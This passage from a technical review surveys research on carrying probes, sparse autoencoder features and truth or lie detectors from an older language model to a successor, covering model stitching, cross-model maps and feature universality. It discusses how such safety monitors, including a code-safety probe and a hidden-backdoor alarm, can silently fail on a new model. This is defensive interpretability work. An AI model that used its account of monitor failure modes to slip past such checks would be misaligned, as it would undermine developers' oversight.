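They also replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to make 6,000 examples of each. These stitched successfully into the digit network. The same method worked with a network trained on ImageNet, except at its two earliest joins. In another test, a sender trained on photographs fed the last layer of a network trained to recognise birdsong. The stitched network sorted ten classes of photograph with 88% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78% on its own task.

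Smith and colleagues think these stitches work mainly because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, so the stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiver will give the desired label. A stitch can even change the labels. When the researchers stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to call each 7 an 8, and so on for the other digits, it succeeded, especially in later layers. An earlier paper, *Model Stitching* (2022), also reported odd behaviour, including successful stitches from a sender's late layers to much earlier layers of the receiver.

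The same thing could happen to the developers. Suppose the successor represents which project each program comes from but does not represent flaws at all, and all the unsafe code in the developers' examples comes from one project. A stitch trained on safety labels could map that project's code to where the older model puts unsafe code. The old check would then appear to work until someone tried it on a different project.

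A failed stitch is hard to interpret too. The networks may be incompatible, or the training may not have found a map that exists.

### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trace the problem to differences between inputs that a sender ignores. The colour network represents a red 3 and a red 8 almost identically, but the digit network treats them as different. Ordinary stitching never compares the two networks on such pairs, so the researchers add a backward test to the usual forward one. If the sender represents two inputs identically, the receiver on its own should process them as the stitched network does.

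Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary training image and record the sender's representation of it.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender gives the noise image almost the same representation.
3. Train the stitch on these artificial images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and measure how well its predictions agree with the receiver's.

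If the sender recognises cats by one coloured pixel, the artificial image may contain that pixel but little that resembles a cat. The receiver won't recognise a cat in it, so the stitch learns a poor translation and fails on real pictures of cats. If the sender and receiver use the same cues, both should recognise the artificial image as a cat, and the stitch should work.

The researchers stitched four senders into the same receiver, an image classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from different starting values, a network with a different training objective, and a network trained on images in which the colour of a few added pixels revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, all four scored high in the deep layers. Under the new test, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and it soon fell to chance for the network that relied on coloured pixels.

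Fitting a map without labels did not avoid the original problem. Ordinary stitching still joined the pixel network successfully when the researchers trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's representations instead of the correct labels. So a map that the developers fit on unlabelled text could still match a property to a different one that always occurs with it in that text.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are, so they judge their test by whether it separates networks that should intuitively be different. They tested only image classifiers. Adapting the method to language models would be harder, because a search can change a pixel gradually but has to replace a word outright.

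Moving information in both directions also makes the comparison stricter. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, notes that stitching runs one way and can exploit information that the sending network represents but does not use. Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information affecting its behaviour into a few coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between networks. In one task, small networks read a series of symbols and must output the same number of symbols. If one network has counted seven and another three, moving the count from the first to the second should make the second output seven. The method showed that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on their task. A test like this could help the developers check whether the successor uses the mapped concept in its own computation.

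### Stitching large vision models

The early stitching experiments used small networks trained on the same data. Mai and colleagues stitched large vision models trained on different data and with different objectives, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. They found that the result depends heavily on how researchers train the stitch.

One common method trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's representation at the join. When Mai and colleagues did this at an early layer, the error at the join was tiny, but the receiver's remaining layers amplified it. Another common method trains the stitch directly on the final task. A stitch trained this way from layer 2 of DINOv2 into SigLIP2 reached only 25% accuracy on a difficult image-classification test. Training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final representation raised accuracy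 to 51%, close to the 54% that a linear classifier reached using SigLIP2 alone.

The best method was to match the final representation first and then train on the task. At layer 22 of 24, it reached 72% accuracy, well above either model with a linear classifier. Because the stitch was a small two-layer network, it might have improved accuracy by itself, so Mai and colleagues also inserted the same stitch into each model alone. The joined models still did better, which suggests that each contributed something the other lacked.

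This control does not answer Smith and colleagues' objection, because the stitch could still have matched different cues that happen to predict the same label. But the results do show that a small error at the join can be a poor guide to whether a translation works. Similarly, the rotation carried facts between monolingual models better than a more accurate affine map did.

### A driving policy that outlives its perception network

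*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies stitching to a change of network version. Some self-driving systems have a perception network, which turns camera and laser readings into a representation of the scene, and a policy, which uses that representation to drive. Engineers may want to replace the perception network without retraining and rechecking the policy. Li, Xiao and colleagues kept an old policy fixed, changed the perception network and placed a stitch between them.

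They fitted a linear stitch to 2,048 pairs of representations. They also used labelled scenes to train a convolutional stitch, which applies the same small map at every position in the network's grid of features. They tested both stitches in one simulated driving scenario, a right turn at a junction without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other errors. The original system scored 98.6.

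| Change to the perception network | No repair | Linear stitch | Convolutional stitch | Policy retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting values | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Different sensor layout | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Trained on real streets instead of simulated ones | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

When only the starting values changed, a linear map almost fully repaired the system. This supports the idea of translating an old component instead of rebuilding it. The sensor change needed the more flexible stitch, which took 0.91 hours to train, compared with 22.18 hours to retrain the policy. Unlike the stitches, retraining also needed 70,000 more steps of driving in the simulator.

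The third row is weaker evidence for translation. The perception network had learned from real streets and did poorly in the simulator, so even a retrained policy got little useful information from it. The convolutional stitch learned from labelled simulated scenes, so it may have improved the perception network's output as well as translating it.

The researchers could also measure success directly, because a badly translated representation leads to crashes and missed turns. The developers have no comparable score for code whose flaws nobody can find. Even with such a score, performance in one scenario is weak evidence about performance in rare situations.

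### Maps between language models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the developers' plan in language models, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They paired a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2). For each pair, they chose a layer in the smaller model and matched it to the layer in the larger model with the most correlated activations.

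They then trained two affine maps together. The upward map T↑ converts the smaller model's representation h_A into the larger model's format, and the downward map T↓ converts the larger model's representation h_B into the smaller model's:

T↑(h_A) = h_A P↑ + b↑,  T↓(h_B) = h_B P↓ + b↓.

The training loss has four terms, where MSE is the mean squared difference between two representations of the same token:

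L = MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B).

The first two terms reward accurate translation in each direction. The last two, weighted by α, encourage the maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues used α = 1. Training needed only ordinary, unlabeled web text.

They tested the maps by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in the other. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The percentages compare each result with the model that finishes the computation.

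| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Smaller to larger and back | Larger to smaller and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under +1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

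A loss of 2.36 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 9%, and a loss of 3.28 means about 4%. The stitch from Gemma-2 2B into 9B therefore did worse than either model alone. The larger model's later layers seem to depend on information that the smaller model did not compute or the map did not preserve.

The opposite direction worked better for Gemma, with a loss 8.3% above the smaller model's own. Using an old probe on a larger successor requires mapping in this direction.

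The almost perfect round trips from the smaller model don't show that the larger model can use what the upward map produces, because the computation starts and ends in the smaller model and never passes through any of the larger model's layers. The low loss shows only that the two maps undo each other, as they were trained to do. For Gemma, the 39% increase suggests that the larger model often can't use the upward map's output.

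### What the maps carried across

Chen and colleagues used the same maps to move whole sparse autoencoders to the larger models. They combined the weights that detect features with the downward map, and the weights that rebuild the representation with the upward map. This produced a new autoencoder for the larger model without further training.

The transferred autoencoders performed much worse than the originals. The share of unexplained variation rose from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. One reason is that a transferred autoencoder can detect no more independent directions than there are numbers in the smaller model's representation. It was still a useful starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, starting from it instead of from random weights reduced the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variation by 30 to 50%.

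In the GPT-2 pair, structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. To separate the two kinds, the researchers rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the subject, such as by replacing a list of fruit with a list of animals. Features that stayed active, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. A concept such as code safety would probably be semantic, so a map's average quality would be a poor guide to whether it carries that concept.

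A feature that transfers may not keep exactly the same role. One feature in GPT-2 small reduced the activity of an attention head. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still reduced the activity of one head but also increased the activity of another.

For probes, the results were more encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M's representations and applied them to Pythia 160M's, after using the downward map. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. They also tried probes that used only a few autoencoder features. Those transferred reasonably well on most tasks but not on the ones involving code and languages, where the researchers had to retrain them. Retraining restored their accuracy, so the translated features still held the information, but the old weights no longer read it correctly.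 (The transfer of probes for truth and lies is a separate subject.)

They tested steering vectors by using them to make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. Each vector was the difference between the model's average activations on text in that language and on English text. After mapping a vector to the other model, they measured again how strongly to apply it. The table shows the share of answers in the intended language for seven of the 20 languages.

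| Language | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the vector from 2B | 2B with its own vector | 2B with the vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the larger model answered in the intended language 32% of the time with its own vectors and 22% with transferred ones. The average loss of 10 percentage points hides these differences because it combines near-total failures in languages such as Greek and Czech with results from languages such as French, where the larger model's own vector happened to be poor.

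Languages more common in the web text generally transferred better. The map was fitted to the same kind of text, so rare languages had little influence on it. The developers could face the same problem with rare kinds of flaw, so they should include plenty of relevant code in the text they use to fit the map.

Steering also transferred less well when the researchers tried to make the models follow formatting instructions. They suspect that the map's training data lacked the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat, which came just before the point where they computed the vector. Versions of a model tend to differ most at that point, so a map for reading a successor's answers would need training on conversations as well as documents.

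In all three pairs, the models differed in size but came from the same family and shared a tokeniser (the rule for splitting text into tokens). A successor trained on new data, with a new design and tokeniser, would be a harder test.

### Translation without paired examples

All the maps so far were trained on pairs of representations of the same input, or on labelled examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs neither. It translates one model's text embeddings (one vector per passage) into another's using only a collection of embeddings from each model, and the two collections can come from entirely different passages.

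This is possible if both collections have the same distinctive shape. If someone rotates an irregular cloud of points, only one rotation will fit it back onto the original. The method can fail for the four programs in the simplified example because their points form a square, which looks the same after every quarter-turn. The developers can't tell from the shape alone which rotation to use. One quarter-turn makes the old probe right about all four programs, and the opposite one makes it wrong about all four.

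In vec2vec, a small network called an adapter converts each model's embeddings into a shared format. A shared network processes them, and another adapter converts the result into either model's format. Translation from model 1 to model 2 is

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁,

where A₁ is the input adapter, T the shared network and B₂ the output adapter, applied in that order. Other networks learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Further penalties require that an embedding survive conversion to the shared format and back, that it survive a round trip through the other model's format, and that translation preserve the inner products between passages. Each part matters. For one pair of models, removing the round-trip penalty cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

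Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. They translated new embeddings and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the target model was the same passage. Six of the 20 translations between five text models were between models built on the same base, whose embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 are a better test of the method, and in those vec2vec found the right passage in 82 to 100% of cases.

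Accuracy depended on the kind of text. On tweets, with only 800 candidates, the same 14 translators were right 53 to 100% of the time. On medical records they were right only 1 to 60% of the time, though even 1% is far above chance. Translators to or from CLIP, which had also learned from images, were right 0 to 72% of the time on the original kind of text. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

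Dar later replaced the adversarial training with a much simpler method, which learns a nearly pure rotation:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters.
2. Match the clusters across models by comparing how similar they are to one another.
3. Use the matched cluster centres as anchors, and give every passage a relative representation.
4. Pair each passage from the first model with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours from the second, and fit a rotation.
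5. Refine the rotation by repeatedly translating, matching and fitting again.

To reduce the effect of bad matches, Dar repeated the first two steps 30 times and combined the anchors. With about 26,000 passages per model, the method found the right passage in 96 to 100% of cases for all 20 translations. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and some runs for that pair still produced a poorer map. Dar tested only the original kind of text, so it is unknown whether this method is also weak on medical records.

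The success of a near-rotation is good evidence that these models arrange passages in similar ways. But embedding models learn to place related passages close together, so their distances between passages are more likely to match than those in the hidden layers of ordinary language models.

Finding the right passage is also easier than preserving all its properties. In Dar's results, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71 after subtracting the average embedding (0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees). The translations were close enough to pick the right passage out of 8,192, but a probe for a subtle flaw might depend on the part that didn't match.

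The developers can create pairs by running both models on the same code, so they don't need a method that works without pairs. The failure on medical records is more relevant to them. A map that is nearly perfect on everyday text can fail on specialised text, so they would have to test theirs on the kinds of code where they intend to rely on it.

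## Whether different models contain the same individual features

Similarity scores and fitted maps compare whole representations. The universality claim is more specific: separately trained networks learn the same individual features. For example, if one language model has a feature for French text, another does too. If the claim is true, developers who have checked a feature in the older model could look for its counterpart in the successor.

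In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues matched single neurons, the individual numbers in a representation, between image networks with different starting values. They found that some neurons reliably had a counterpart and others had none. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the speculative claim that different networks generally learn the same features, partly because curve detectors appear in several image networks. Neurons in language models provided little support for this claim. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values, and found that 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs.

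Neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, though. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Most recent work therefore uses sparse autoencoders to separate the features and compares those instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a representation h into a list z with one activation per feature, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the representation:

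z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z is usually much longer than h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus an offset. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most activations at zero. In the common TopK design, the function σ keeps only the k largest activations, while an older design penalises the total activation. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

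In the simplified older model, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0) for safe, (−1, 0) for unsafe, (0, 1) for long and (0, −1) for short. It rebuilds safe, long code at (2, 1) as 2 × safe + 1 × long. But a dictionary with one direction for each of the four pieces of code rebuilds them just as well, using one active feature for each instead of two. That dictionary has a feature for safe, long code and none for safety in general. The model is the same in both cases, so a feature's absence from a dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

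### Pairing features across models

Two dictionaries for the same model share its coordinates, so researchers can compare feature directions by their cosine similarity. Between models the coordinates are unrelated, and researchers compare activations instead. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this procedure:

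1. Run both models on the same text and record every feature's activation at every token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard poor pairs: those that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, those with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens, and those in which several features share one partner.
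4. Compare how the remaining features' directions are arranged in the two models.
5. Repeat the comparison with the same features paired at random.

For the fourth step they mainly used SVCCA, which reduces each set of directions to its main components, finds the combinations of those components that correlate best across the two sets, and averages their correlations. A middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and one of Gemma-2 9B scored 0.70 out of 1, against 0.009 for random pairs. The rank correlation between the two models' distances was much lower, at 0.195, but still far above the random level of 0.0004. Here too, distances were less similar across models than other kinds of structure were.

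The researchers also compared groups of features that activate most strongly on tokens from one subject. The table gives SVCCA scores, with the average for random pairs in brackets.

| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma-1 2B and Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
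| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Every group beat its random pairing except countries in the Gemma models, where the difference could be due to chance. Some groups are small (the emotions group in Pythia has 24 features), so the ranking of the groups means little.

These scores cover only the pairs kept after the third step, typically about 20%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, Lan and colleagues kept 7%, and those scored 0.3. The discarded pairs would have lowered the scores considerably. The study therefore shows that two models share an organised subset of features, but it can't show whether the rest are missing from one of the models or only from its dictionary.

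### Different dictionaries for the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the features in each pair one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

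The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features when each had about 32,000 features for one layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% when each had 131,000 for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately which texts would activate the feature. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

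Dictionaries that were larger or allowed more features to be active at once shared a smaller proportion of their features. Longer training raised the proportion. The older design with a penalty was more consistent than TopK. Earlier studies that used the older design with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% of features shared between seeds in GPT-2.

Two features can also pass the 0.7 threshold and still respond to different inputs. Each of the four features in the first dictionary for the simplified older model has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a feature in the second, so all four would count as shared. But the "safe" feature in the first dictionary responds to all safe code, while its match in the second responds only to long safe code.

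If two dictionaries for one model disagree this much, a mismatch between models may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained separate dictionaries for four language models and paired each feature with its best match in another model. The median correlation was 0.45. Two dictionaries for the same model, Qwen3 1.7B, reached only 0.77 under the same rule. Differences between dictionaries therefore explain part of the mismatch between models but probably not all of it, although the same-model comparison used only one pair of seeds. Matching individual neurons in the same way gave a correlation of only 0.14.

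### Stable regions beneath unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 dictionaries, differing only in the seed and each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted how often each feature had a match in the other runs. The average feature had a match in about 75% of them. About half were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used an easier test, which compared only the decoder directions.

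The researchers tested how much stable and unstable features contributed by removing groups of each. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected how well the dictionary rebuilt the representations, or how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the rebuilt representations. Removing the stable features worsened both much more.

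Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the region of the representation they covered did. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for most of the variation among those in other runs. For example, suppose some property of code varies within a flat plane. One dictionary might represent the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active features. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared.

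Artificial data produced the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues built representations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered a given feature in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

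Training on more data makes dictionaries share more features, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the representations almost as well but shared only 2% of its features with the large-data one. At 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Accurate rebuilding is therefore no evidence that someone else would find the same features. The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data end up with the same features if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary, which the plane example lacks. In GPT-2, about 8% of features remained unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

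The developers' probe is largely unaffected by this problem, because it reads a direction in the representation without using a dictionary. The problem would affect a check that relies on a named feature, such as an alarm that sounds when a "hidden backdoor" feature becomes active. If that feature had no counterpart in the successor's dictionary, the developers should first find out how often it reappears in new dictionaries for the older model.

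### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that features depend on the dictionary. The paper assumes that every representation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from one fixed list. It proves that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. Its example is someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

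The theory predicts that a small dictionary will recover the most common atoms, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, one from Google's Gemini series and one from Nvidia's Nemotron series, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis, which identifies the directions of greatest variation.

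This is compatible with the poor agreement between large dictionaries. The 70% amounts to about 2,900 mostly common features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The theory guarantees recovery only for atoms that are common compared with all those too rare to fit in the dictionary, so a concept as rare as a hidden backdoor would be among the last to become stable.

The researchers also matched features between the two embedding models. Of the 131,072 features in each, about 11,000 (8%) had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one at 0.5 or above. The shared features included ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings, milkvetch plants and comments in source code, so they aren't limited to broad subjects. But most features had no close partner, and without a comparison between seeds at this size, nobody can tell how many of the missing matches are due to the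 dictionaries.

### One dictionary for several models

If separate dictionaries divide the same region differently, researchers can avoid the problem by training one dictionary for all the models at once. Ognev and colleagues did this for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which come from four developers and use four tokenisers. Their method, SharedSAE, has 32,768 features and gives each model its own encoder and decoder. It trains as follows:

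1. All four models read the same text. A program cuts the text into short pieces that end at a token boundary in every model, and takes each model's representation at the end of each piece.
2. Each model's encoder turns its representation into activations for the shared features.
3. The method rescales the four lists of activations so that no model dominates, adds them up and selects the 128 features with the highest totals. Half the time, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone, so that the dictionary will also work with a single model.
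4. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's representation from that model's activations for the selected features, and also from each of the other models' activations.

When each model selected its own features, the shared dictionary was nearly as accurate as separate dictionaries, explaining 80.3% of the variation in the representations on average, compared with 83.1%. When the researchers put the rebuilt representations back into the models, next-token predictions were also nearly as good as with separate dictionaries.

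All four models independently selected 59 of the same 128 features for a typical token, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The median correlation between two models' activations of a shared feature was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 for separate dictionaries of a single model.

Training directly rewards this agreement, so it is weaker evidence that the models already shared the features. In a smaller run, removing the reward for rebuilding one model from another's activations lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, although the models still selected features together. An encoder could also tie a feature to a different cue that always appears with it in the training text, as trained stitches do. On Wikipedia articles, which the dictionary had not been trained on, the correlation was 0.72, so most of the agreement did not depend on the training text.

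The researchers also had each of 90 features labelled once per model, based on the passages that activated it most. For 88 of them, all four labels described the same concept. The features' effects on the models' outputs were less similar. When the researchers strengthened a feature and listed the 30 tokens it made most probable, two models' lists typically had 19% of their tokens in common. Lists for mismatched features had none in common. The 19% understates the similarity because models may express the same concept in different words. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. Still, a shared feature is stronger evidence that two models detect the same concept than that it affects their outputs in the same way.

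The most useful result for developers is that new models can be added later. The researchers froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another developer, did as well with the shared dictionary as with their own. The dictionaries that Chen and colleagues moved to larger models through a fitted map lost much more accuracy before retraining. SharedSAE has been tested only on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, mostly at a late layer. It also optimises for features that models share, which leaves features that exist in only one model as a separate problem.

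### Which features recur, and whether truth is among them

Features that are active more often are generally more likely to recur. In GPT-2, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. But Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features that were active more often than those shared by all nine dictionaries.

Stability also depends on the kind of feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Unstable features typically involved fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones involved phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meaning. But a convincing description isn't evidence of stability. Features from dictionaries trained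 on a GPT-2 with random weights also received descriptions that predicted their activity well, yet few of them reappeared with a new seed.

Ognev and colleagues searched the shared dictionary for more abstract concepts. For each of 13 families of concepts from earlier research, they wrote eight pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. To pass, a feature had to distinguish the texts in all four models, and its strongest activations on new text had to show the same concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to the topic of the texts instead. The six that passed respond to praise, negative emotion, hedging, conditional statements such as "it would seem", commands, and programming operations. The praise feature worked in both English and French.

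The programming feature is closest to the developers' concern, but it responds to operations such as reading a file, whether or not the code is safe. Its 50 strongest activations in each model came from only eight or nine passages, so its meaning is less certain than that of the other five features.

None of the six features tracks truth, deception or intent, and the paper doesn't name the families that failed. The subjects that Lan and colleagues compared, such as emotions and the calendar, don't cover truth, deception or intent either. Hedging comes closest, but it marks how confident a sentence sounds, and a false sentence can sound confident. These studies therefore leave open whether models share a feature for truth. Most of the direct evidence comes from probes, which researchers can train on true and false statements without a dictionary.

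## Moving truth and lie detectors from one model to another

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. Before developers use one on a successor model, they need to know how well it works on new kinds of statements in the model they trained it on, because a probe that fails when only the topic changes is unlikely to work on a different model.

### Truth directions inside one model

Early truth probes did badly on this test. In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two published methods and found that the probes often failed on familiar statements with a "not" inserted. They also argued that, even in principle, labeling statements true or false cannot determine whether a probe learns to track truth or another property that accompanies it in the training statements, such as being widely believed.

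Later that year Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models have a truth direction that carries over between topics. They found it with a simple probe, whose weights are the average representation of true statements minus the average representation of false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares some of their published scores with those of classifiers that were given only the wording of the statements and used no language model. The table shows the share of statements classified correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. The two models are versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

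| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Locations of cities | The same, with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

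The classifier scored zero because it had learned from true statements like "Ninety is larger than sixty" that a statement is true if the bigger number comes first. In "smaller than" statements, putting the bigger number first usually makes the statement false, so the classifier got all of them wrong. The probe on the 13B model did almost as badly, which suggests that it had also learned to track the order of the numbers.

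This can happen even if the model represents truth. Suppose it represents each statement by two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 if the larger number comes first and −2 if it comes second. Among "larger than" statements, the true ones are all at (1, 2) and the false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe trained on them has weights (2, 4). The true statement "Sixty is smaller than ninety" is at (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe classifies it as false. If the training set contains equal numbers of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the weights become (2, 0) and the probe classifies every statement correctly.

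The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. Each training set pairs statements so that the misleading cue no longer predicts truth, and the probes then work on an unrelated subject where wording alone is useless. This is good evidence that these models have a direction related to truth and that a probe trained on narrow data can miss it. It only partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, because a correct translation is also one that most translators would accept, so a probe for what informed people believe would have scored just as well. In the code example, such a probe would detect what reviewers would think of the code rather than whether it has a flaw.

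More realistic questions cause the same problem. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They measured each probe's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower AUC means the probe tends to score incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

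On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. On three other sets of questions and claims, tested with eight of the models, the average AUC of probes trained only on TruthfulQA fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth set, HaluEval, these probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present, but the direction they used was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (absolute cosine similarity of 0.08).

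Training on several datasets at once raised the average on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-trained models. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which stayed at or below 0.56. The developers with the code probe should therefore train it on many kinds of flaw, and test it on kinds they left out, within the older model before they consider a successor.

### What descendants inherit

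A detector is easiest to move to a new model when a company makes that model by training the older one further. Shire and Kim found that harmful-prompt probes still ranked prompts well after such updates without any map between the models, although the probes' thresholds sometimes failed. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found something similar for attention heads.

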